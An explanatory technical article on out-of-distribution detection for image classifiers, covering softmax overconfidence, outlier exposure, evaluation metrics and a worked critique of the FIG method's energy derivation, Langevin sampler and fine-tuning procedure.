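# Fine-tuning a classifier on outliers from its own implicit generator, and other generated-outlier training for out-of-distribution detection

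## Why classifiers are confident on unfamiliar inputs, and how training on outliers helps

A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of them. A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks will assign a photograph of a mountain to one of those three classes, often with high probability. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe the "closed-set assumption" behind this problem. Developers train and test on data from one distribution, but a deployed system can receive inputs from outside it. One remedy is to add outliers, inputs from outside the known classes, to the training data and train the classifier to assign no class a high probability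 for them. The outliers can be real or generated by a program.

Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution and usually show something outside the known classes. But a shift in distribution can leave the class unchanged. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts it as ID.

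### From logits to confidence

The last layer of the network gives each class a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. With $f_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$ on input $x$, and $K$ classes,

$$q(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Suppose an image gets logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these, 93.6%. Another image, with logits of 1, 0.5 and 0, gets probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and a confidence of 50.6%.

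Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over all the classes:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}q(k\mid x)\log q(k\mid x).$$

Entropy approaches 0 when one class has nearly all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For three classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.10. The confident prediction above has an entropy of 0.27, and the hesitant one has an entropy of 1.02.

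Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, so softmax discards anything the overall level of the logits might reveal about an input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The classifier's confidence was 1.0, after rounding, for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a photographed house number. The logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which does keep the overall level, was 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 photograph and 7.11 for the house number.

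The exponential also magnifies gaps between logits. Doubling the logits in the example to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 93.6% to 99.7%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many overconfident predictions to the exponential's rapid growth. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

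### What ordinary training leaves open

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log q(y\mid x)$ over training inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$. If the confident image above really is a cat, it contributes $-\log 0.936$, or about 0.07, and training can reduce that further by widening the gap between the cat logit and the others. The average covers only training examples, so no term depends on the output for a mountain. Softmax also has no "none of these" option, since the three probabilities must add up to one. The output for inputs far from the training data is therefore whatever the fitted weights extrapolate to. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2021) also attributes overconfidence to the absence of OOD samples from training.

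*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows how one very common kind of network extrapolates. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each logit changes at a steady rate. For almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part in the region, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit, and softmax drives the confidence towards 100%.

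Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. They also proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on training points, behave differently and approach equal class probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a fix for ReLU networks that adds an extra class, whose score dominates those of the original classes far from the data.

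That repair concerns inputs far from the data, but many troublesome inputs are close to it. CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks but none for pickup trucks, which are a class in CIFAR-100. A pickup shares most of the features that separate a truck from a cat, so it is unsurprising that a classifier confidently labels it "truck". Inputs that closely resemble the known classes are usually called near OOD, and those that plainly do not are called far OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, both collections of object photographs, in the near group, and digits, house numbers, textures and scenery in the far group. ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, which makes it hard to judge resemblance by eye, so they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them.

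### From confidence to a detector, and how to score it

A classifier's confidence can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is misleadingly high on them, as long as it is higher on familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel built the standard baseline on this. Their detector flags an input as OOD when its maximum softmax probability, the confidence defined above, falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the image at 93.6% passes and the one at 50.6% is flagged. People often set the threshold to accept a large share of ID inputs, such as 95% in an example from *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Setting it this way requires no OOD data.

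A stricter threshold catches more outliers but also rejects more legitimate inputs, so researchers usually evaluate detectors with a measure that does not depend on a single threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random ID input. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

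FPR95 is the false-positive rate at a single threshold, the one that catches 95% of the positive class. Lower is better. Papers differ in which class they treat as positive, and an invented test set of 20 ID and 20 OOD images shows how much this choice can affect the result.

| Confidence | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0 |
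| 0.40 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

If OOD is the positive class, the detector has to catch 19 of the 20 outliers, so it must flag every image scoring 0.85 or below. That also flags five ID images, so FPR95 is 25%. If ID is the positive class, the detector has to accept 19 of the 20 ID images, so it must accept every image scoring 0.80 or above. That also accepts two outliers, so FPR95 is 10%. The classifier and images are the same in both cases, and AUROC is 93% in both because swapping the labels doesn't change the ranking.

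Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution (ID) inputs wrongly flagged as outliers. Liu and colleagues, like many others, treat ID data as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector misses. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that these are different metrics with the same name, and that some papers never state which one they use. Readers therefore need to check each paper's convention before comparing FPR95 figures.

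Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also criticize benchmarks for often letting the threshold change from one OOD test set to the next, which a system in use cannot do. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in the gap between their ID and OOD scores, and so in how much a slightly wrong threshold would increase their errors.

### Adding outliers to the loss

If the ordinary loss says nothing about unfamiliar inputs, the obvious move is to add a term that does. Hendrycks and colleagues call this outlier exposure (OE). The classifier keeps learning its normal task on ID data while a second term penalises confidence on a set of outliers:

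$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[L_{\text{out}}(x')\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $D_{\text{in}}$ for the ID training data and $D_{\text{out}}$ for the source of outliers. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. For a classifier with the maximum-probability detector, Hendrycks and colleagues use the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction,

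$$L_{\text{out}}(x')=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_\theta(k\mid x'),$$

which is smallest when every class gets probability $1/K$. If the image with logits 4, 1 and 0 is in fact an outlier, its penalty is 2.40. At logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 the penalty would be 1.18, close to the minimum of 1.10. The derivative of the penalty with respect to each logit is $q_\theta(k\mid x')-1/K$. For the confident image that is 0.60 for cat, −0.29 for dog and −0.32 for truck, so a training step lowers the cat logit and raises the other two.

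Other penalties have the same form. Hein and colleagues penalise the logarithm of the largest class probability. Liu and colleagues use an energy score, the negative of the log-sum mentioned earlier, which is computed from the logits. They push it below one margin for ID inputs and above another for outliers. In each case $\lambda$ is a compromise, since too heavy a penalty could hurt performance on the original task. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, aiming to barely affect classification accuracy.

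A classifier can be trained with outliers and the two-term loss from the start, or trained normally first and then fine-tuned briefly with them. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues trained normally for 100 passes over the data and then fine-tuned for 10. They found that training from scratch with outliers usually gives a better classifier and detector, but it takes longer and can need more memory. Fine-tuning has another advantage when the outliers are artificial, because the finished classifier's mistakes can guide their generation.

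Wan and colleagues criticize the uniform target for ignoring how similar an outlier is to each class. A school bus, for example, resembles a truck much more than it resembles a cat, but the uniform target gives both classes equal probability. They instead use a softened version of the classifier's own prediction as the target. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach, arguing that uncertainty and being OOD are different properties. A dark photograph that could show a cat or a dog deserves low confidence, yet it is ID. In their view, outlier exposure does not remove this mismatch. The objection seems right, and it limits any detector that relies only on confidence. But confident answers about mountains are still a problem, and the penalty is meant to lower that confidence.

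### Where the outliers could come from

The objective does not specify $D_{\text{out}}$, and the methods that follow differ in how they choose these outliers. Inputs outside a few known classes are practically endless, so any training set can hold only a small sample of them. A useful sample contains inputs on which the classifier is currently confident, because the penalty's gradient vanishes once the prediction is uniform. The inputs must also lie outside the known classes, or the penalty will lower the classifier's confidence on classes it should recognize. Outliers closer to the training data tend to receive more confident predictions, but they are also more likely to belong to a known class. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that if a trivial cue distinguishes all the outliers, the network can satisfy the penalty by learning little besides that cue.

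Real datasets are the most direct source of training outliers. For their CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. Such a dataset has to exist for the domain, and someone has to filter it. For a fair test, it must also share no categories with the evaluation outliers. Otherwise, as Zhang and colleagues observe, detection becomes ordinary supervised classification.

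Noise outliers take almost no effort to make. Hein and colleagues made half of theirs from random pixels and half by shuffling the pixels of training images, then blurred both. In a stronger version of their method, they searched near each noise image for the variant that gave the classifier its highest confidence, so the classifier was already helping to make its own outliers.

Zhao and colleagues take that idea further with FIG ("fine-tuning discriminators by implicit generators"), where "discriminator" means the classifier. FIG derives a distribution over inputs from the classifier's own outputs and draws outliers from it, without a second network. The alternative is to train a separate generator, typically as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces samples and another, the discriminator in the more common sense, is trained to distinguish them from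 real data. This adds a second training problem, but the generator can learn what the training images look like and produce samples near the edge of their distribution.

The most recent source of outliers is an existing generator trained on a large image collection, usually a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) lists Dream-OOD, a 2023 method that produces photorealistic outliers this way, among the established options. Signals from the classifier can steer the generator towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The generator can make these pictures realistic, which a classifier has no reason to have learned to do, but the method then depends on a large model and the contents of its training collection.

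## Deriving a generator from a trained classifier and sampling from it

FIG computes the outlier term of the training loss on images that the classifier gets wrong. To find them, Zhao and colleagues turn the classifier's entropy into a probability distribution over images, then replace that distribution with an energy function, which assigns each image a number. They search for low-energy images by taking noisy gradient steps from random static. The algebra linking the entropy to the energy contains errors, and correcting them does not restore the link. Lowering the energy still tends to produce confident predictions, but for a reason unrelated to the derivation.

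### A density built from entropy

A confident prediction has low entropy, so Zhao and colleagues start from a function that is large where the entropy $H(x)$ is small:

$$G(x)=c-H(x),\qquad c\ge\log K.$$

They treat $G$ as an unnormalised density, so only ratios of its values matter, and an image with twice the $G$ of another is twice as probable. Entropy never exceeds $\log K$, so the condition on $c$ keeps $G$ from going negative. They call the resulting distribution an implicit generator because the formula adds no weights to train.

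For the earlier classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, the image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has an entropy of 0.27, so its $G$ is 0.82 when $c=\log 3\approx 1.10$. The image with logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 has a $G$ of 0.08, so the first image is about ten times as probable. A larger $c$ reduces this ratio. At $c=5$, the values of $G$ are 4.73 and 3.98, and the first image is only 1.2 times as probable.

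So $G$ is only mildly biased towards confident images. With ten classes and the smallest allowed $c$, an image at half the maximum entropy is half as probable as one predicted with complete confidence. If these higher-entropy images greatly outnumber the confident ones, they would also make up most exact samples from $G$. The energy function that replaces $G$ is far steeper.

A sample that the classifier labels confidently can be ID or OOD. A photograph of a dog that it recognises has low entropy and a high $G$, and so does a patch of static that it mistakes for a dog. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, but assume that most samples will be OOD because the known classes are few and the generated samples are diverse. They contrast $G$ with the joint energy-based model, an earlier method that derives a density from the overall level of the logits and, in their view, tends to generate ID-like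 images.

The assumption is plausible, though the number of pixels supports it better than the number of classes does. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and almost no combination of them looks like a photograph. The classifier still gives a prediction for every combination, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found that classifiers can be confident even on pure noise. A search that starts from static and stops once the prediction is confident will therefore very probably stop at an image that looks like nothing in the training set. This argument depends on where the search starts, because $G$ itself contains no term that separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

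### The chain of bounds

Zhao and colleagues call sampling from $G$ intractable because they have no formula for the normalised distribution. They therefore look for an upper bound on $G$ with the form of an energy-based model, in which an input's probability is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, so inputs with lower energy $E(x)$ are more probable.

Write $h(x)=\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$ for the sum of the exponentials, and leave out the $(x)$ after each logit. Putting the softmax formula into the entropy gives

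$$G(x)=\frac{\sum_k f_k e^{f_k}}{h(x)}+\log\frac{e^{c}}{h(x)}.$$

The first bound removes the logarithm. For any positive number $u$, $\log u\le u/e$, with equality at $u=e$. Setting $u=e^c/h(x)$ gives

$$G(x)\le\frac{\sum_k f_k e^{f_k}+e^{c-1}}{h(x)}.$$

This step is correct. Next they write the right-hand side as $e^{-A(x)}$, where

$$A(x)=\log h(x)-\log\Big(\sum_k f_k e^{f_k}+e^{c-1}\Big),$$

and look for a lower bound on $A$, since a lower bound on $A$ is an upper bound on $e^{-A}$. They need one inequality for each of the two logarithms. The printed ones are

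$$\log h(x)\ge\sum_k f_k$$

and

$$\log\Big(\sum_k f_k e^{f_k}+e^{c-1}\Big)\le\sum_k f_k e^{f_k}-e^{c-1}+1.$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves a constant and the energy function

$$E(x)=\sum_k f_k-\sum_k f_k e^{f_k}=\sum_k f_k\big(1-e^{f_k}\big).$$

The conclusion is that $G(x)$ is at most $e^{-E(x)}$ times a constant. They drop the constant and define the implicit generator by $q(x)\propto e^{-E(x)}$.

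### Where the derivation fails

The last two inequalities are false as printed. The counterexamples and other figures in this check come from simple arithmetic, not from the paper.

Take two classes with logits (10, 10). The logarithm of the summed exponentials is $\log(2e^{10})$, about 10.7, while the sum of the logits is 20. The paper cites Jensen's inequality for this step, but that inequality involves the average of the logits:

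$$\log h(x)\ge\log K+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k.$$

At (10, 10) both sides of the correct version equal 10.7. Using it would lead to a different energy function.

The printed version holds when the average logit is at most $\log K/(K-1)$, which is 0.26 for ten classes, and trained classifiers may often come close to meeting this condition. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits sum to zero across the classes, so a plain gradient step doesn't change the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes. The average logit therefore tends to stay near zero, where small random initial weights put it. Logits of (10, 10) are a counterexample to the inequality, but a real network would be unlikely to produce them.

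The second inequality has a sign error. The standard bound, $\log(1+v)\le v$, gives $\sum_k f_k e^{f_k}+e^{c-1}-1$ on the right. With ten logits of zero and $c=\log 10$, the left side is 1.30, the printed right side is −2.68 and the correct one is 2.68. The error is harmless because it affects only the constant, and another sign change a few lines later cancels it.

The errors remain in the current preprint. *Statistical Methods for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhao's 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Technology Sydney, repeats both inequalities unchanged. The university's library lists the 2022 journal version by Zhao and colleagues as closed access. Their laboratory page refers readers to the preprint and mentions no correction.

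Repairing the steps would not help much, because the final bound holds trivially. Every term $f_k(1-e^{f_k})$ is zero or negative, since its two factors have opposite signs unless both are zero. So $E$ is never above zero, and $e^{-E}$ is never below one. The constant in the bound, $e^{e^{c-1}-1}$, is always at least $c$, the largest value $G$ can take. For ten classes with $c=\log 10$, $G$ cannot exceed 2.30 and the constant alone is 14.6. The same bound would hold for any energy that is never positive, even one unrelated to the classifier.

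An upper bound can also rank inputs differently from the function it bounds, so the two can peak in different places. The table compares the energy with the entropy for five sets of logits. The last column uses the version of the energy that FIG samples from, which first divides every logit by 5.

| Logits | Confidence | Entropy | Energy | Energy after dividing logits by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
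| (10, 0) | 99.995% | 0.0005 | −220,255 | −12.8 |
| (10, 10) | 50% | 0.69 | −440,509 | −25.6 |
| (0, −10) | 99.995% | 0.0005 | −10.0 | −1.7 |
| (5, −2.5, −2.5) | 99.9% | 0.009 | −742 | −2.1 |
| (5, 5, −10) | 50% | 0.69 | −1,484 | −5.2 |

The logits (10, 10) give the maximum entropy for two classes but a lower energy than (10, 0), so the supposed generator assigns a higher probability to the image whose class probabilities are equal. The third row has the same class probabilities as the first but a much higher energy. The logits in each of the last two rows sum to zero, so the printed inequality holds for both, but the order is still wrong. Dividing by 5 shrinks the numbers but fixes none of these problems.

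Even where the energy ranks images correctly, it gives very different probability ratios from $G$. For the cat-dog-truck classifier, $G$ made the confident image about ten times as probable as the hesitant one. Their energies are −216.1 and −2.0, which give a probability ratio of $e^{214}$, or roughly $10^{93}$.

The detour was also unnecessary. *MCMC* (2025), an overview of sampling methods in graphics and machine learning, explains that the gradient of a log-density does not depend on the normalising constant, since a constant factor becomes an additive constant under the logarithm and then vanishes. A sampler that uses only this gradient could work with $G$ directly:

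$$\nabla_x\log G(x)=-\frac{\nabla_x H(x)}{c-H(x)}.$$

An automatic differentiation library computes this in one backward pass, and setting $c$ slightly above $\log K$ avoids a division by zero. The distribution $e^{-E}$ also has an unknown normalising integral, which Zhao and colleagues avoid computing by using a gradient-based sampler. They could have used the same sampler for $G$, although the mildness of $G$ might have made its samples less useful.

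### Why lowering the energy can still work

The slope of each term explains what happens during the search. For a single logit $f$,

$$\frac{d}{df}\,f(1-e^{f})=1-(1+f)e^{f}.$$

This derivative is zero at $f=0$ and otherwise has the opposite sign to $f$, so each term peaks at $f=0$ and decreases on both sides. A step that lowers the energy therefore tends to push logits further from zero, which usually widens the gaps between classes.

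The two sides are far from symmetrical. At a logit of 5 the slope is −889 and at 10 it is −242,290. On the negative side it never exceeds 1.14. Since the input affects the energy only through the logits, the downhill direction for the pixels is a weighted sum of the directions that raise each logit:

$$-\nabla_x E(x)=\sum_k\big[(1+f_k)e^{f_k}-1\big]\nabla_x f_k(x).$$

The largest positive logit gets by far the greatest weight. If two classes are ahead of the rest, the step pushes both logits up but pushes the larger one harder, so a small lead tends to grow. The search is therefore unlikely to end at an exact tie such as (10, 10), even though that tie has low energy, at least if the two logits can move separately. The logits of two classes that share most of their features, such as cats and dogs, might well rise together for longer.

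Dividing the logits by 5 softens this contest. Without it, a logit of 10 gets 272 times the weight of a logit of 5. With it, the ratio is 4.8. Zhao and colleagues introduce the division to keep $e^{f}$ within the range a computer can represent. (They use the letter $c$ for the divisor as well, though it has no connection with the constant in $G$.)

With two classes whose logits are $a$ and $-a$, the energy is $-a(e^{a}-e^{-a})$, which falls steadily as the gap between the logits widens. The entropy does too, so the two agree completely. With more classes, they agree less closely. In the running example, with logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, a step that lowers the entropy raises cat and lowers both dog and truck. A step that lowers the energy raises cat strongly, raises dog slightly and gives truck no push. Both steps make the classifier more confident in cat.

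That also makes the contrast with the joint energy-based model look overstated, since that model's sampler mostly raises the largest logit too.

Experiments give the looser argument some support. Zhao and colleagues plotted the classifier's confidence on generated images during fine-tuning, and it started close to 100%. Although the energy is a poor stand-in for entropy, descending it did lead to inputs about which the classifier was almost certain before fine-tuning.

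### Langevin sampling

To draw images from $e^{-E}$, Zhao and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, a method that alternates between moving downhill on the energy and adding random noise. In its standard form, each step is

$$x_t=x_{t-1}-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla_x E(x_{t-1})+z_t,\qquad z_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\epsilon I).$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $z_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$, drawn independently for every pixel value.

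*Clarifying MCMC-based training of modern EBMs* (2022) explains the idea with a grain of pollen in a glass of still water. Gravity pulls the grain towards the bottom, where its potential energy is lowest, while molecules knock it about at random. The knocks keep it from settling at the bottom, and the share of time it spends at each height is proportional to $e^{-U}$, where $U$ is its potential energy. In the sampler, an image takes the place of the grain. Scaling the pull by $\epsilon/2$ and giving the noise a variance of $\epsilon$ makes the two balance at the right distribution.

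A one-dimensional example shows how a finite step upsets that balance. If the energy is $x^2/2$, the target is a bell curve with variance 1. At $\epsilon=0.1$, each step multiplies $x$ by 0.95 and adds noise with variance 0.1. In the long run the variance $v$ satisfies $v=0.95^2v+0.1$, which gives 1.026, slightly above the target. At $\epsilon=1$, the variance settles at 1.33. Smaller steps reduce the error, but the sampler needs more of them to move the same distance.

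The standard fix is a Metropolis–Hastings correction, which treats each step as a proposal, compares the probabilities of the old and new points, and sometimes rejects the move. According to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024), deep learning researchers rarely use the correction, perhaps because it complicates the algorithm and requires the energy as well as its gradient. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports that most researchers find they can skip it when the steps are small enough. A second problem, described in the same paper, is that Langevin sampling has trouble moving between separate low-energy regions. FIG partly avoids this by starting every image from fresh noise, so different runs can end in different regions even if no single run visits more than one.

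Researchers are still working on the correction. In *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models*, Lam, Farghly and colleagues (2026) developed accept-or-reject steps for diffusion models, which provide the gradient of a log-density but not the density values that such steps normally compare. One of their methods is exact, and another is an approximation that adds almost no computation. FIG would not need either, because a single forward pass gives the energy of any image.

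### The sampler line by line

FIG's printed algorithm changes the standard step in several ways. It takes a trained classifier and produces one image as follows.

1. Set every pixel value to a random number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the range to which the training images are scaled. Set the step size $\epsilon$ to 0.1.
2. Run the classifier on the image, divide the logits by 5, and compute the energy from them.
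3. Compute the gradient of that energy with respect to every pixel value, and keep only its sign.
4. Move each value by $\epsilon/2$ in the direction that lowers the energy.
5. Add Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$ to each value.
6. Clip anything below −1 to −1 and anything above 1 to 1.
7. After every 100 steps, multiply $\epsilon$ by 0.9.
8. Repeat from the second line until the classifier's confidence in the image stops changing.

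Lines 3 to 6 amount to

$$x_t=\operatorname{clip}\Big(x_{t-1}-\frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\hat E(x_{t-1})\big)+z_t,\,-1,\,1\Big),$$

where $\hat E$ is the energy with the divided logits. Zhao and colleagues report that the confidence settles within 10 to 100 steps. The step size therefore hardly ever gets the chance to shrink, and training images come from a sampler running at a constant 0.1. The loop condition in the algorithm is simply "while not converged", without a numerical tolerance.

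At $\epsilon=0.1$, the drift in line 4 moves every pixel value by 0.05, and the noise in line 5 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. Suppose a pixel value is 0.30, its gradient is positive and the noise is 0.20. The new value is 0.30 − 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.45, an increase, although a decrease would lower the energy. Another pixel at 0.90, with a negative gradient and noise of 0.25, would reach 1.20, and the clipping brings it back to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the drift is about 6 levels of brightness and the typical noise about 40.

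With noise more than six times the drift, a single pixel value moves in the intended direction only about 56% of the time, ignoring the clipping. The search can still make progress because the drifts' effects on the energy add up across pixel values, while the noise mostly cancels out. Suppose for simplicity that all 3,072 values of a 32×32 image have gradients of equal size $g$, and that the energy is roughly linear over one step. The drift then lowers the energy by $0.05\times 3{,}072\,g$, or about $154g$. The noise changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.32\times\sqrt{3{,}072}\,g$, or about $18g$, so the drift's effect is nearly nine times as large. At 224×224 pixels the ratio is about 61. Unequal gradients would reduce both ratios, and a network is not linear over steps this large, but the margin is wide enough to suggest why a handful of steps can be sufficient.

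### How far this is from exact Langevin sampling

Zhao and colleagues rely on Welling and Teh's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2011) for the claim that the images come from $e^{-E}$. That paper covers sampling the weights of a statistical model using only part of the data at each step. It requires step sizes that shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit, so that the sampler can reach any region from any starting point. Welling and Teh call their case for convergence "an intuitive argument".

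FIG's schedule does not meet the condition on the sum. The first hundred steps, at 0.1 each, add up to 10, the next hundred add up to 9, the next to 8.1, and so on, so the total would not exceed 100 even if the sampler ran forever. In practice the sampler stops after 10 to 100 steps, when the total is between 1 and 10.

Taking the sign of the gradient changes the sampler more than the schedule does. A gradient of 0.001 and a gradient of 1,000 produce the same movement, so the movement no longer depends on how steep the energy is. In one dimension, for example, the energies $x^2/2$ and $50x^2$ define bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. With only the sign of the gradient and small steps, the sampler settles into the same distribution for both, proportional to $e^{-|x|}$, with a standard deviation of 1.41. For images, where thousands of values interact, the signs need not correspond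 to the gradient of any energy.

Clipping changes the process further because values accumulate at exactly −1 and 1. Stopping early leaves each image dependent on its starting noise and on the stopping rule. FIG also omits the Metropolis correction.

Some of these departures are common. *Variational (Gradient) Estimate of the Score Function in Energy-based Latent Variable Models* (2020) notes that researchers often add less noise than the theory requires, to converge faster. *Clarifying MCMC-based training of modern EBMs* describes the usual practice as noisy gradient descent on the energy. FIG keeps the full amount of noise but discards the size of the gradient and uses only its sign. Zhao and colleagues take this idea from methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier, and say that it speeds up sampling and prevents exploding gradients. Preventing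 exploding gradients is a good reason to use the sign, because the slope of the energy grows exponentially.

They also say that following the theory exactly is impossible and unnecessary, since the aim is to find inputs that receive confident predictions. This seems right. Outlier training does not need images in exact proportion to $e^{-E}$, and given the problems with $e^{-E}$ as a version of $G$, exact samples might be no better. But the word "generator" then barely fits, because the images come from a search procedure. Changing its step size or stopping rule would change the distribution of images even with the same classifier.

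The procedure closely resembles an adversarial attack. Zhao and colleagues argue that Langevin dynamics differs significantly from projected gradient descent, a common attack, because the latter solves a min-max problem. But that problem belongs to adversarial training as a whole, in which an attacker and a classifier take turns. Each step of the attack itself moves every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of a gradient and then clips the result. FIG differs in starting at a random point anywhere in the pixel range, adding heavy noise at every step, and using an objective with no target class. Hein and colleagues' adversarial noise is similar but stays close to each starting image.

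### Cost and appearance

Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, about as much computation as training on one example. Using ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, Zhao and colleagues generated 556 images a second at 32×32 pixels with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and 222 a second at 224×224 with one trained on MiniImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes.

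The default is to generate one outlier for every ten training images. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that means 5,000 outliers per pass over the data, or nine seconds of sampling at the measured speed. Each outlier takes 10 to 100 steps, and each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so sampling adds 100 to 1,000 of these passes for every 100 training images. Training a separate generator would be much more work, but sampling can still take most of the computing time during fine-tuning.

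The larger images have 49 times as many pixels, but generation is only 2.5 times slower. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small slowdown to the early stop. By the arithmetic above, the drift's advantage over the noise grows with the number of pixels, which may be one reason the stop comes early. The network could also explain part of the small slowdown, because versions of ResNet18 for large photographs usually shrink the image in the first few layers.

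To see what the implicit generator produces, they turned off the early stop and ran the sampler for 10,000 steps on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They picked images that the CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled "dog" and the SVHN classifiers labelled "6". The ordinary SVHN classifier produced irregular patterns with no visible digit. After fine-tuning with FIG, it produced dark lines that formed a blurry 6. On CIFAR-10, the main difference they describe is more dark regions in the fine-tuned classifier's images. They point out that the samples need not look like real objects, because nothing in the method makes them match the training images.

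The printed settings would leave a lot of noise in the images even in these long runs. With small steps, a pixel whose gradient always pointed the same way would settle into a distribution with a mean only 0.31 from the middle of the range and a standard deviation of 0.53. A shape can still be visible because the eye averages over neighbouring pixels.

The images used for training come from much shorter runs, at the largest step size, with fresh noise added in the last step, so they must look mostly like static. They are therefore likely to be OOD, as Zhao and colleagues assume, but FIG also runs the risk that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about. If every outlier contains heavy static, a classifier could learn to be unsure about static and little else.

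## Fine-tuning on the classifier's own samples and what it changes

FIG fine-tunes a trained classifier on its ordinary training images together with outliers freshly produced by its own implicit generator. Zhao and colleagues found that this raised a ResNet18's average AUROC by 3.8 to 6.7 points, depending on the training data. When they used Gaussian noise instead of the generated outliers, the gain was nearly the same for a classifier of house numbers but almost zero for classifiers of CIFAR images, so searching for confidently misclassified images does add something beyond noise. It is harder to tell how much FIG would help with realistic unfamiliar photographs, because several of the test sets probably contain resizing artefacts.

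### The loss and the training loop

The loss has the two-term form of outlier exposure:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q_\theta(x)}\big[H_\theta(x')\big].$$

The second term favors high entropy on images $x'$ from the implicit generator $q_\theta(x)$, and the two terms have equal weight. The sampler finds images with low entropy, and minimizing the loss then raises their entropy, so a single network does the two opposing jobs that a GAN splits between two networks.

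One round of fine-tuning goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Run the sampler on the current classifier to make one outlier for every ten of them, or about 13 for a batch of 128.
3. Average the cross-entropy over the training images and the entropy over the outliers, and subtract the second from the first.
4. Update the weights with a learning rate of 0.001, the rate at which the original training ended.
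5. Start again with the updated classifier.

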